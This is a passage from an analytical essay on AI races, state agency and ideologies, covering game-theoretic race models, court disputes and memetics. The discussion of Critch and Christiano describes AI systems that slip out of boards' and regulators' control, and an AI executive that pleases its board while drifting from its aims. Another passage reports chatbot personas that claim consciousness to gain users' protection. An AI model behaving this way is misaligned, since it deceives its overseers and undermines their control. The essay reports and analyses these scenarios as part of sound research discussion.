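The courts also disagreed. Anthropic brought two cases because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its criticism, and that one designation also violated the law it was based on. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a 2018 procurement law. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in the continued use of Claude. Both judges in the majority, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, were Trump appointees, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* had noted in April. This doesn't prove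 that politics decided the case, but if either had joined the dissent, the Pentagon would have lost in both courts.

That result may not last. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. A state therefore has a procedure for reconciling contradictory judgements, as List and Pettit would require of a group agent. But the US may take several years to reach a single position on Anthropic, and developers have to decide whether to sign contracts much sooner than that.

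### China from the outside

Allison imagined somebody watching a chess game on a screen that showed only the moves. The viewer would assume that one person was playing each side, even if several departments were moving their own pieces by routine or a committee was bargaining over every move. Foreigners who follow Chinese AI policy likewise see mostly the decisions and little of how they were made. Anthropic's lawsuit put American officials' emails into a public ruling, but outsiders rarely get anything comparable from Beijing. China can therefore look more united than the US just because outsiders know less about its quarrels.

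Even China's visible moves vary. In September, Beijing dismissed the American executives' calls for a slowdown as fearmongering. On 3 November, according to the news site ifeng, the state planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) could threaten human survival. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

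All of this is consistent with a single actor that wants the benefits of AI, fears losing control of it and will not let Americans write the rules. It is equally consistent with the organisational process model, since planners announced standards, diplomats rebutted a foreign proposal and a theory journal published a theoretical essay. The bureaucratic politics model raises the more important possibility that the *Qiushi* essay is one camp's attempt to persuade another, rather than a statement of the leadership's settled view. The text alone is not enough to tell which, and it would be much more informative to see whether the eventual law lets a regulator stop a company from training a model.

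Chinese commentators also treat the US as a single actor. *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), published by the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, concluded that the executives calling for a slowdown wanted to preserve American dominance rather than safety. There was some evidence for this, since Anthropic was buying enormous amounts of computing power and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amodei's essay in favour of slowing down also supported controls on chip exports to China. However, Trump opposed a slowdown to protect the same American lead. If a wish for dominance can explain both supporting and opposing a slowdown, it can't predict which position someone will take. The article works better as an account of what some companies might gain than of what "America" intends.

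The newspaper also describes open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, as China's approach to AI. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, according to a spring 2026 report it cites. Developers had built more than 113,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. But companies release these models, and they have commercial reasons to, such as winning users from more expensive American rivals. The state may mostly just permit the releases. That is still a choice, because Beijing could forbid them, but it is weaker evidence of a national strategy than an order would be.

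Many Americans believe that China's leaders are racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The clearest support for this belief comes from Chinese companies. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence, not just AI that matches people. China's leaders do want a strong AI industry, and they oppose proposals to slow AI development. Their opposition is consistent with a race to superintelligence, but any government that is behind would also be expected to oppose a slowdown proposed by those ahead.

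China's official plans emphasise wide use of AI rather than a race to superintelligence. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an "AI Plus" plan that aims for adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Releasing models for free also fits poorly with a plan to gain a decisive advantage by reaching superintelligence first, although a country that is behind might give models away to weaken the leading country's AI business. The warnings in *Qiushi* fit such a plan even less well. None of this rules out a secret programme, and the chips and engineers used for wide adoption could later be used for a race. There is strong evidence that China's leadership wants AI in every industry but only weak evidence that it has decided to race to superintelligence, though Alibaba may be doing so on its own initiative.

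### Where the country's name is enough

Treating the US as one player works well for predicting whether Washington will accept a slowdown that leaves China free to continue. It will not, at least under Trump, and even Amodei, who wants a slowdown, wants democracies to keep their lead. Treating China as one player works equally well for predicting how Beijing will respond to a proposal that would lock in the American lead. Its diplomats, newspapers and AI companies all have reasons to reject such a proposal. In both cases, almost everyone with influence over the decision would choose the same way, so a forecaster doesn't need to know who will make it. This agreement is a modest kind of unity, since the predictions would succeed even if neither state had goals of its own.

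Treating a state as one player is a poor way to predict its decisions when the people who matter disagree. In January 2026, knowing that the US wanted to beat China was not enough to predict whether the Pentagon would keep one of its leading AI suppliers. That required knowing about Hegseth's contract clause, Amodei's two conditions and, later, which three judges would hear the appeal. How strict Trump's guardrails will be also depends on particular people, and so, probably, does whether China's AI law will bind its largest companies, though that dispute is mostly hidden from the public. If the two countries negotiated an agreement on AI, treating each as one player would help to predict its opening demands, but whether either kept its promises would depend on which officials had to enforce them, and against whom.

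## Can competition drive AI development with nobody steering?

Two governments or two companies may both want AI to advance more slowly and still push ahead at full speed, because each fears what the other would do with a lead. Each side steers its own programme, but neither is aiming for the fast pace that results. Promising each other to slow down could sometimes be enough for both to do so, depending on how much each would gain by racing while the other held back.

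### Two games with one number changed

Suppose Alder and a rival, Birch, must each choose between racing and pacing, which means limiting how fast their AI advances. Neither learns the other's choice before making its own. The table gives Alder's payoffs, with higher numbers for outcomes Alder prefers. Birch's payoffs mirror them.

| | Birch paces | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder paces | 4 | 1 |
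| Alder races (first game) | 5 | 2 |
| Alder races (second game) | 3 | 2 |

The first game is a prisoner's dilemma. If Birch paces, Alder gets 5 by racing and 4 by pacing. If Birch races, Alder gets 2 by racing and 1 by pacing. Alder does better by racing in either case. Birch can reason the same way, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by pacing.

In the second game, racing alone yields only 3, perhaps because the winner would also have to live with an untested model. This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters must work together to catch a stag, but each can catch a hare alone. Alder does best by matching Birch. Let p be the probability Alder assigns to Birch pacing. On average, pacing yields 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p, and racing yields 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, so pacing is better when p is more than 50%. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing yields 5p + 2(1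 − p) = 2 + 3p, which is 1 more than pacing whatever p is.

In the stag hunt, therefore, Alder's choice depends on how confident it is that Birch will pace. If an inspection raises that confidence from 40% to 60%, Alder switches from racing to pacing, although nobody's payoffs have changed. In the prisoner's dilemma, Alder races even if it is certain that Birch will pace, so somebody has to alter the payoffs to make Alder pace, for example with a fine of more than 1 for racing. In an intermediate case where the payoff for racing alone is 3.5, Alder paces only if it is more than two-thirds sure that Birch will too. If that payoff is 4 or more, no amount of confidence is enough.

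Rivals usually meet more than once, which can make pacing worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Birch paces until it sees Alder race, then races in every later round. If Alder races, it gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in each later one, so pacing is better for Alder if the chance of another round is always above one in three. But this works only if Birch can see what Alder is doing and no single round is decisive. If a company expects the first very powerful AI to end the contest, the prospect of later losses won't deter it from racing.

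By late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international means of slowing AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. As that title suggests, people usually describe the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Martin does too in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, explaining that no company wants to slow down without some assurance that the others won't take advantage. But in a single prisoner's dilemma, a self-interested company would race even if it were certain the others would slow down. If an assurance would be enough, the companies are in something closer to a stag hunt. Companies in either game could want a rule that binds them too, so their public statements don't show which game they are in.

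Whether competition drives the players to build AI depends largely on how dangerous they think it is. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) starts with an arms race in which each side loses 1 by building, and a side that builds alone takes 10 from the other. Building is the better choice whatever the other side does. Grace then supposes that building by anyone destroys everything, so a rival's project is no reason to start one's own. In an intermediate version, building brings a 50% chance of destruction. Building alone then has an average payoff of −1, compared with 0 if neither side builds. If the other side builds, the payoff is −6 for joining in and −10 for holding back. Each side should therefore do what the other does, as in a stag hunt.

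With the same payoffs, a developer does best by copying its rival whenever the chance of destruction is between 45% and 90%. Below 45%, the ordinary arms race returns. This range applies if extinction is no worse than losing everything to a rival. If extinction is ten times as bad, the lower limit falls to about 8%. Grace reports that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10%, which includes the new limit. Two executives could therefore agree about every commercial fact and still be playing different games, because one thinks extinction slightly more likely or minds a rival's victory slightly more. If only one of them sees a prisoner's dilemma, that one will race, and the other, expecting this, will race too.

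### How a race erodes safety

Real developers also decide how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with n teams, each of which has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

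The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All teams then choose the same safety level s, which is the probability that the winner's AI works, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, where e is the difference in value between one's own success and a rival's. The cut also adds a disaster risk of ε in the 1/n of cases that the team would have won anyway. The expected gain and expected loss balance when s = µ/(en), and if µ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety.

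The next table shows the probability of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas with µ = 2. At this value, differences in capability can matter up to twice as much as precautions.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
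| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity (e) and extra teams raise the risk in this model. More surprisingly, information about rivals' capabilities can raise it too, because a team that doesn't know the race is close has less reason to take risks. When every team's capability is known to all, a team with a lead of Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/e. At that level, the second team would have to take so much risk to overtake the leader that winning would be no better for it than losing. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

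There are exceptions. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks. If µ is large, adding teams can then make a disaster less likely, because this makes a weak team less likely to win. If µ and e are both small, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

The model suggests a difficulty in turning a race into a successful stag hunt, because inspectors who confirm that a rival is pacing itself may also reveal how close that rival is. Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy, in turn, makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. Frontier developers advertise their test scores, so they probably know more about one another than developers do in the safest version of the model.

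The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that a single winner takes everything, that all teams are equally hostile and that they agree on what each precaution is worth. It also has no regulator, as a reader pointed out in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race*. Another comment there suggested that AI may need to be safe in some respects just to work well. For example, a company whose model deletes its customers' files will lose sales whether or not it is racing. Precautions against such failures put a team at little disadvantage in the race, and competition may even encourage them. The model applies best to rare dangers that customers don't notice until it is too late.

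### Moloch

Every team in the model steers its own project, but none chooses a 42% chance of disaster. In 2014 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander called outcomes like this Moloch, a name he took from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. Alexander imagined a country with a rule that citizens must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who disobeys or fails to enforce the rule. Everyone, including the leaders, hates the rule but obeys it for fear of the others.

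Alexander's more realistic examples include arms spending and factory owners who would like to pay higher wages. In each, one competitor gains an advantage by giving up something valuable. The others have to do the same or lose, so everyone ends up in the same relative position as before, but without the thing they gave up. Alexander thought four things slow this process: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and workers, and coordination through laws or customs. For an AI developer, spare resources might mean enough cash to delay a launch without going bankrupt.

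Scott Alexander's "Moloch" is a memorable name for destructive competition, but it covers two different games. In his example of a country where people give themselves electric shocks because anyone who stops is killed, the shocks would end if everyone expected everyone else to stop, as in a stag hunt. If factory owners are in a prisoner's dilemma, one who raises wages loses money even when the others are sure to do the same, so that industry needs a minimum wage. Alexander did not believe Moloch was a real demon. He described the system as an agent to make it obvious how little it resembles one, and he compared the way incentives shape institutions to the way terrain shapes a river.

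Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that this pessimism assumes completely selfish people, and that it would help a great deal if they were only 95% selfish. In the prisoner's dilemma between Alder and Birch, that small change wouldn't stop Alder from racing. If Alder counts each of Birch's points as 5% of one of its own, racing against a pacing Birch is worth 5.05 and pacing only 4.2. Alder would have to give Birch's points more than a third of the weight of its own before it preferred to pace. A little generosity does matter when racing alone gains less. If it were worth 4.1 points instead of 5, the same 5% would keep both companies pacing as long as each expected the other to.

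### Processes that outlast their participants

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) introduces processes that are robust, because they continue after a disturbance, and agent-agnostic, because it hardly matters who does which part. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and whoever happens to be in front chooses the way. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one friend to leave the group.

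Critch's main example for AI is a story in which companies buy software to manage their staff, and companies without it fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, too fast for regulators or even their own boards to follow, and eventually use up resources that people need to survive. Two other versions end the same way. In one, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In the other, banks automate to keep up, whereas in the first version the companies stop using banks. Critch attributes this ending to a control loop in which slow companies lose business until they speed up or close.

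Such a loop comes close to steering, since it restores the industry's speed when one company slows down. But unlike the friends, who all want dinner, the companies don't have to want the whole industry to go faster. If customers and investors began to reward well-tested models, the same competition would push companies towards testing. Critch advises against calling these processes agents, and recommends changing the pressures on companies as well as the companies themselves. Some agent-agnostic processes are desirable. For example, Critch endorses a proposal for a market in which private regulators would compete to find better ways of controlling AI.

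The alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy replied that the story depends on AI systems failing their owners. A company whose AI truly served its shareholders could compete just as hard, then spend the proceeds on what the shareholders wanted, including their own survival. Christiano also thought that caring about people would not be much of a handicap. An investor who saved 95% of income while everyone else saved 99% would still have at least about half of their original share after the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

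Critch answered that boards would loosen their control gradually. A board would tell its AI chief executive to check in less often because rival boards had done so, and would approve every step while wishing the others would stop. Christiano regards an AI that keeps its board happy while drifting from what the board really wants as a standard case of misalignment. A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which describes its scenario as similar to Critch's in many ways. They therefore disagree mainly about whether better AI or better bargains between companies would be the more effective remedy, and less about what might happen.

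Carl Shulman, a co-author of the race model, doubted that the process would be so hard to stop. The United States, its main allies and China account for about two-fifths of the world's economy and an even larger share of its AI and computing industries, and their governments regulate companies over dangers much smaller than extinction. If their own AI advisers honestly warned them, they would have the means and a motive to stop the process. Critch still saw at least a 10% chance that rival cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out.

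A later reviewer thought Critch's post was one of the most important ever written on the subject, but objected that its stories assume companies nearly always make the most efficient change. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can resist changes. If competition takes ten years to hurt a cautious developer, its leaders have that long to make real choices.

The history of machine tools supports this objection. American manufacturers could automate them by recording and replaying a skilled machinist's movements, or by numerical control, in which the machine follows a program written in an office. The historian David Noble found that managers preferred numerical control partly because it took power away from machinists. MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, accepts much of this history but adds that an industry that puts control over its workers ahead of profit will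 shrink unless something protects it. Military funding arguably protected the American manufacturers for a while, but many of them later lost out to Japanese companies that cared less about controlling their workers. Competition eventually hurt the American manufacturers for their choice, but only after they had reshaped the technology.

### Does technology follow its own path?

A bolder claim is that technology has a direction of its own, which companies can only follow. Its best-known advocate, the French thinker Jacques Ellul, argued in *The Technological Society* that efficient methods crowd out all others and create problems that call for more such methods, until people serve the system they built. The political theorist Langdon Winner, who examined the fear of runaway technology in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), thought that people often adjust their goals to suit their machines. The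 historian Kranzberg, who cites both books, notes that the same technology can have very different results in different circumstances.

Winner was not a simple technological determinist. MacKenzie retells his account of the low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, near New York. Their builder, Robert Moses, left as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, and the buses that might have carried poor people to his public beach were twelve feet high. Moses could have built the bridges higher, so the technology didn't dictate their design.

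People often discuss AI in deterministic terms. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* finds an example in an October 2025 lecture by the US senator Bernie Sanders, who presented AI as something nobody is in charge of. Martin sees a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if a technology is possible, somebody will eventually invent it. A technology ethicist in Discover's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* considers such claims misleading and sees them as the latest form of an old determinism.

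MacKenzie accepts that some technologies improve steadily along a trajectory but doubts that such trajectories are natural. They persist partly because people expect them to. Engineers set their targets by the trend, investors pay for whatever it requires, and each company assumes that its rivals will keep up. In *Inventing Accuracy*, a history of missile guidance, MacKenzie argues that even the growing accuracy of nuclear missiles resulted from particular pressures and politics and was not an inevitable result of technical change.

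This resembles a stag hunt in which everyone races because everyone expects a race. Whether talk of an AI race has changed rivals' expectations is a separate, historical question. Expectations can't make an impossible chip work, and in a prisoner's dilemma a company would race whatever it expected its rivals to do. But MacKenzie's explanation weakens the common argument that steady progress must have been inevitable. Ten years of steady progress may show only that people planned for it, and they might have planned for something else.

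### Technologies that people held back

People do not always pursue a valuable technology as fast as they can, and Grace lists many cases of restraint. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. In the 1970s, biologists organised a moratorium on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and followed it with research guidelines. Countries have also held back nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. Hardly any country tries to improve its population by editing embryos, even though no explicit international agreement forbids it. China imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies.

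Markets can also be slow when nobody is holding them back. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people think and leave room for real choices. But Fleming's contemporaries may not have realised what the mould was worth, whereas investors in AI are confident that it is valuable.

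Not all of these cases are good tests. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harm that would not directly affect them. Biological weapons may not qualify because, as Grace admits, they may not be useful. Edited embryos would take twenty years to become productive adults, so a government that forbids them gives up little that its present leaders would enjoy. A regulator imposed the vaccine ban on companies that might otherwise have gone ahead, so the ban is good evidence that a government can restrain competitors but poor evidence that they restrain themselves.

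Another objection is that restraint only delays a technology. The vaccine trials eventually resumed, and the biologists went back to work under their new guidelines. But the purpose of pacing is delay, and a delay of thirty years would be far longer than most supporters of slower AI want. Grace also complains that people treat any temporary obstacle as worthless.

More seriously, a country or company that slows down alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. Even then, racing is not always the better choice in Grace's calculations. In one example, the rival puts everything into speed, and a player who puts everything into safety has no chance of finishing first. But half of that player's safety work also protects the rival's AI, and that protection is worth more than the lost chance of winning. The result depends on invented numbers and, above all, on the rival using the safety work.

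AI also involves far more money than most of the technologies on Grace's list. According to Axios, about 40% of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI. Martin cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5% of US economic output in 2027. Anyone trying to slow AI down therefore has to overcome objections from shareholders, suppliers and governments that count on the growth.

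Nuclear weapons are perhaps the closest precedent, because a few powerful rivals wanted them badly and feared one another. Grace counts the effort to stop the weapons' spread as an impressive example of coordination, and most countries have never built any. The non-proliferation treaty came into force in 1970, but the United States and the Soviet Union, which were already racing, still kept tens of thousands of warheads. Most of the deep cuts came after 1987, when the two countries agreed to inspect each other's missile sites.

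## Can an ideology be an agent?

If a race continues only because everyone expects it to, a change in people's beliefs could slow AI development without any change in technology or funding. Some writers go further and treat the beliefs themselves as agents that recruit people, resist criticism and use their believers' work for their own ends. An idea can act only through people, and it has no memory apart from its believers' memories and writings. The view is less absurd than this makes it sound, because natural selection can make things without purposes look as if they had them.

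### How copying can look like purpose

The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for anything that people copy from one another, such as a tune, a catchphrase or a way of building arches. Genes that happen to get copied more often become more common, and after many generations they look as if someone had designed them to spread. Dawkins suggested that the same could happen to memes. This process requires only copying, occasional variation, and some versions that spread faster or last longer than others.

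Suppose 100 people believe that faster AI is good. Ninety-nine hold a plain version, and each month they win just enough converts to replace those who lose interest. The other believer adds that anyone who agrees but stays silent is causing deaths. If this addition makes the second version's following grow by 20% a month, it will have about 237 believers after 30 months, or 71% of the total. The doctrine will then look as if a clever recruiter designed it, even if nobody chose the extra clause to win converts.

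A meme can also spread even when its believers do badly. Dawkins's example is priestly celibacy. A gene that made people celibate would soon disappear, but the idea of celibacy can spread if priests without families have more time to teach. Dawkins also stressed that genes and memes have no foresight. Selection favours whatever is spreading now, whereas a person can accept a loss this year for a gain next year.

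The anthropologist Dan Sperber objected that people seldom copy ideas. For Sperber, one thing is a copy of another only if the information that makes them alike came from the original. When one person's laugh sets off another's, the two laughs are similar, but the second person already knew how to laugh. If a chain of people each redraw the previous person's drawing from memory, a meaningless scribble soon becomes unrecognisable, but a five-pointed star survives because everyone recognises a star and draws one from their own knowledge. An ideology might be stable for the same reason. Two engineers at rival companies could each decide, without any contact, that AI is coming whatever they do, because the thought makes their jobs easier to live with. Better evidence of copying would be a shared detail that nobody would invent twice, such as an odd phrase or a mistaken statistic.

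Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who built mathematical models of how cultures evolve, think cultural evolution can work without exact copies. A child may average the vowels of many adults, and the local accent still changes over time. In their models, ideas spread because people imitate the successful, go along with the majority or keep what works for them. Selection can still explain which ideas become common, but much of an ideology's apparent purpose is that of the people choosing it.

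### From occult spirits to AI forums

The word "egregore" is much older than "meme" and comes from the Greek for "watchers", a name for angels in the ancient Book of Enoch. French occultists revived it in the nineteenth century, and later occultists used it for a spirit that a group creates by thinking alike. The rationalists, an online community that tries to improve human reasoning and gathers on the forum LessWrong, use the word without its supernatural meaning. *Egregores*, gilch's glossary entry for the AI Alignment Forum, defines an egregore as a collective of people that seems to act like a being in its own right, such as "America" or "Microsoft". It often works against its members' interests, as a parasite would.

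People also use the word for shared beliefs. The arguments for group agency apply to Microsoft because it has a board, a payroll and procedures for settling disagreements, but a shared belief has none of these. *Ogregores and Agency (Greenbriar 2)* (2025) avoids the confusion by discussing only organisations, and borrows a test from the philosopher Manuel DeLanda. An organisation is the relevant actor if its policies and routines would stay the same when the people in its posts of authority were replaced. A belief can also outlive all its original believers, but it has no posts to refill. It survives by definition if new believers replace the old ones, so its survival is not evidence of agency.

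In 2022 a LessWrong contributor who writes as Valentine argued that an AI takeover had in a sense already begun, with human brains as the hardware. On this account, communism, Nazism and the conspiracy theory QAnon are living things that compete for land, money, political power and, above all, minds. They do best with people who are numb and out of touch with practical reality, because such people are easy to direct. Valentine expected these creatures to evolve defences against anyone who began to think clearly about the dangers of AI. On this view, technical safety research addresses the wrong problem, and individuals should first work out which ideas are directing them.

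One of Valentine's examples is the American tax return, which remains laborious although the technology to simplify it exists. Valentine says the head of TurboTax, which sells tax software, would lose the job if they stopped serving the creature behind this. But ordinary incentives are enough to explain this without a creature above the company. A company that makes money from difficult tax returns has a reason to lobby for them, and its shareholders have a reason to replace a chief executive who stops lobbying.

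Critics on LessWrong replied that the people who had done most for AI safety had concentrated on concrete problems, and that movements to free people from society's bad ideas usually give them worse ones. Someone also pointed out that the most accurate forecasters read a lot of news and seem unharmed by it. Valentine answered that forecasters are safe because they find out whether they were right. This sensible restriction on the theory implies that ideologies should influence people most on questions that take a long time to settle, such as whether AI will be good for humanity in the end, and much less on whether a new model will sell.

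### Agents made of agents

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit is more cautious. In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), Kulveit observes that agents often consist of other agents, as a company consists of departments and a state of citizens. Kulveit's working test for such layered agents is whether Dennett's intentional stance is useful for both the whole and its parts. Kulveit thinks the mathematics to describe them is missing, and compares current knowledge of them to knowledge of conflict and cooperation before game theory, when generals and gamblers knew a good deal but had no common way to express it.

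A good theory would describe the whole and its parts with the same kind of mathematical object. It would allow them to hold different beliefs and allow one to have goals for the other, as when a company wants more loyal employees. Kulveit would also like it to define what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts. Such a definition might help distinguish an ideological movement that serves its believers from one that exploits them.

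As a simple starting point, a reviewer of Kulveit's post suggested that a group has a collective goal only if some set of beliefs and preferences would make its joint choice strictly better than every alternative. Suppose two players each toss a fair coin to choose heads or tails. Each may have a good reason to randomize, since an opponent could exploit a predictable choice. Together they have produced a lottery over four results. A lottery's average value can't be higher than the value of its best result, so no preference makes the lottery strictly best, and under this test the pair has no collective goal. This matches the finding by Jørgensen and colleagues that a country is hard to model as one agent when a randomly drawn citizen decides. But the test is too easy to pass in other cases, since two strangers who both happen to pick heads would pass it, as would Dennett's lectern.

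Shallow Review's *Aligning what?* estimates that the equivalent of five to ten full-time researchers work on this kind of question. With so few people, the field unsurprisingly has no accepted way yet to distinguish a movement with a goal from a group of people who agree.

### Why the idea of replacing humanity might spread

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Kulveit also uses evolutionary reasoning to explain why successionism would catch on. Successionism is the view that AI will replace humanity and that this would be good, or at least nothing to resist. Kulveit calls it false and dangerous but mostly leaves that argument aside.

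Kulveit's explanation is that people who build advanced AI feel conflicted. Most have heard the argument that humans could lose control of it, yet they keep building it and want to think of themselves as good. Many feel sad that human achievements may stop mattering, dread extinction or want to be on the winning side, and everyone has grown up seeing technology improve life. People keep and repeat ideas that resolve these conflicts because they bring relief. They try out combinations of claims already in circulation, such as that humans are cruel apes, that AIs are our children, that preferring one's own species is a prejudice like racism, and that nobody can stop history, and they keep the most comforting ones. Kulveit expects these ideas to appeal most to those closest to the leading AI companies, and to become more appealing as very powerful AI gets nearer.

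Chatbots complicate the objection that ideas act only through people, because chatbots can also repeat and defend ideas. Kulveit describes two opposing pressures on chatbots. A chatbot persona that claims to be conscious may spread and win users' protection, while AI companies have commercial reasons to make their products seem harmless and content.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that one could write almost the same essay about AI safety, and that it is bad form to explain opponents' views psychologically before answering their arguments. Other readers gave examples of what that essay could say. One was the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that people enjoy believing in AI catastrophe because it gives them a secret and momentous insight. Another was that people who think disaster is nearly certain may be relieved that their own failures will hardly matter. Kulveit conceded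 that several examples would have been better, but still thought successionism needed a special explanation, because it doesn't help anyone predict or build anything and almost no philosophers endorse it. A further objection was that many successionists simply trust in progress and never felt the fear or sadness that the idea supposedly relieves.

Kulveit supports the account with quotations rather than surveys, so it is still a hypothesis. If it is right, successionism should be more common among AI developers who take the dangers seriously than among those who dismiss them. But ordinary motivated reasoning would produce the same pattern without any evolution of ideas. The evolutionary account also predicts that more comforting versions of successionism should displace less comforting ones over the years, even if the arguments for them are no better, but nobody seems to have checked whether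 this has happened.

### One ideology or seven?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a broader claim about the beliefs behind AI. Their acronym TESCREAL covers seven overlapping movements:

- transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance people radically
- Extropianism and cosmism, whose followers hope that new kinds of minds will spread through space
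- singularitarianism, the expectation that machines will soon far exceed human intelligence
- rationalism
- effective altruism, which uses evidence and reason to do as much good as possible
- longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future

In a 2024 paper, which Gebru's research institute DAIR summarises in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres argue that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at every kind of task, has its roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that eugenicists' prejudices remain widespread among the people building AGI. In the abstract, republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, they also argue that engineers can't properly test such an undefined system for safety, and ask why so many researchers treat AGI as an unquestioned goal.

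Much of their evidence is about personal connections and money. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres, a former longtermist, links the philosopher Nick Bostrom to most of the seven movements. Bostrom was an Extropian in the 1990s and helped found longtermism, and his institute shared offices with the main effective altruist organisation. Ben Goertzel, whom Torres credits with naming AGI, also wrote a cosmist manifesto. Gebru says Anthropic received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists. Torres concludes that the bundle is "kind of a cohesive entity" that goes back to the late 1980s.

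In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan agrees that there are shared assumptions. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay will cost lives. Yet both believe that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon be very strange and that AI will do much to shape it. Republicans and Democrats also share assumptions that a medieval peasant would notice. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding them all, although many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) likewise distinguishes the general concept of AI safety from particular conceptions of it. The TESCREAL ideas belong to one conception, and someone can reject it and develop another.

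The disagreement between Yudkowsky and Andreessen is the main difficulty for the claim that the bundle steers AI, because believers who campaign to stop AI and believers who campaign to speed it up are not jointly moving it towards an aim. This is so even if, as Torres holds, both sides want the same future and their dispute is about how likely AGI is to kill everyone. The bundle may still have changed the course of AI development greatly, by convincing talented and wealthy people that AGI was the most important thing to build or to prevent.

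The movements' shared ancestry in eugenics is weaker evidence that they form a single entity. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, two leaders of the early eugenics movement, also developed much of modern statistics, and a person can use a correlation without sharing their politics. Gebru and Torres also give more recent examples, such as prominent longtermists who approvingly cited Charles Murray, an author known for disputed claims about race and intelligence. These examples are evidence about those people, but they don't show that one entity connects all seven movements.

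### Capital that builds itself

The English philosopher Nick Land treats capital as the main agent. In the 1990s he described the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that has to build itself out of human resources. This science-fiction image describes a feedback loop in which companies invest in technology, the technology raises profits, and competition forces them to reinvest, so each round tends to come faster than the last. Land predicts in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* that people will be too slow to deal with the process coherently.

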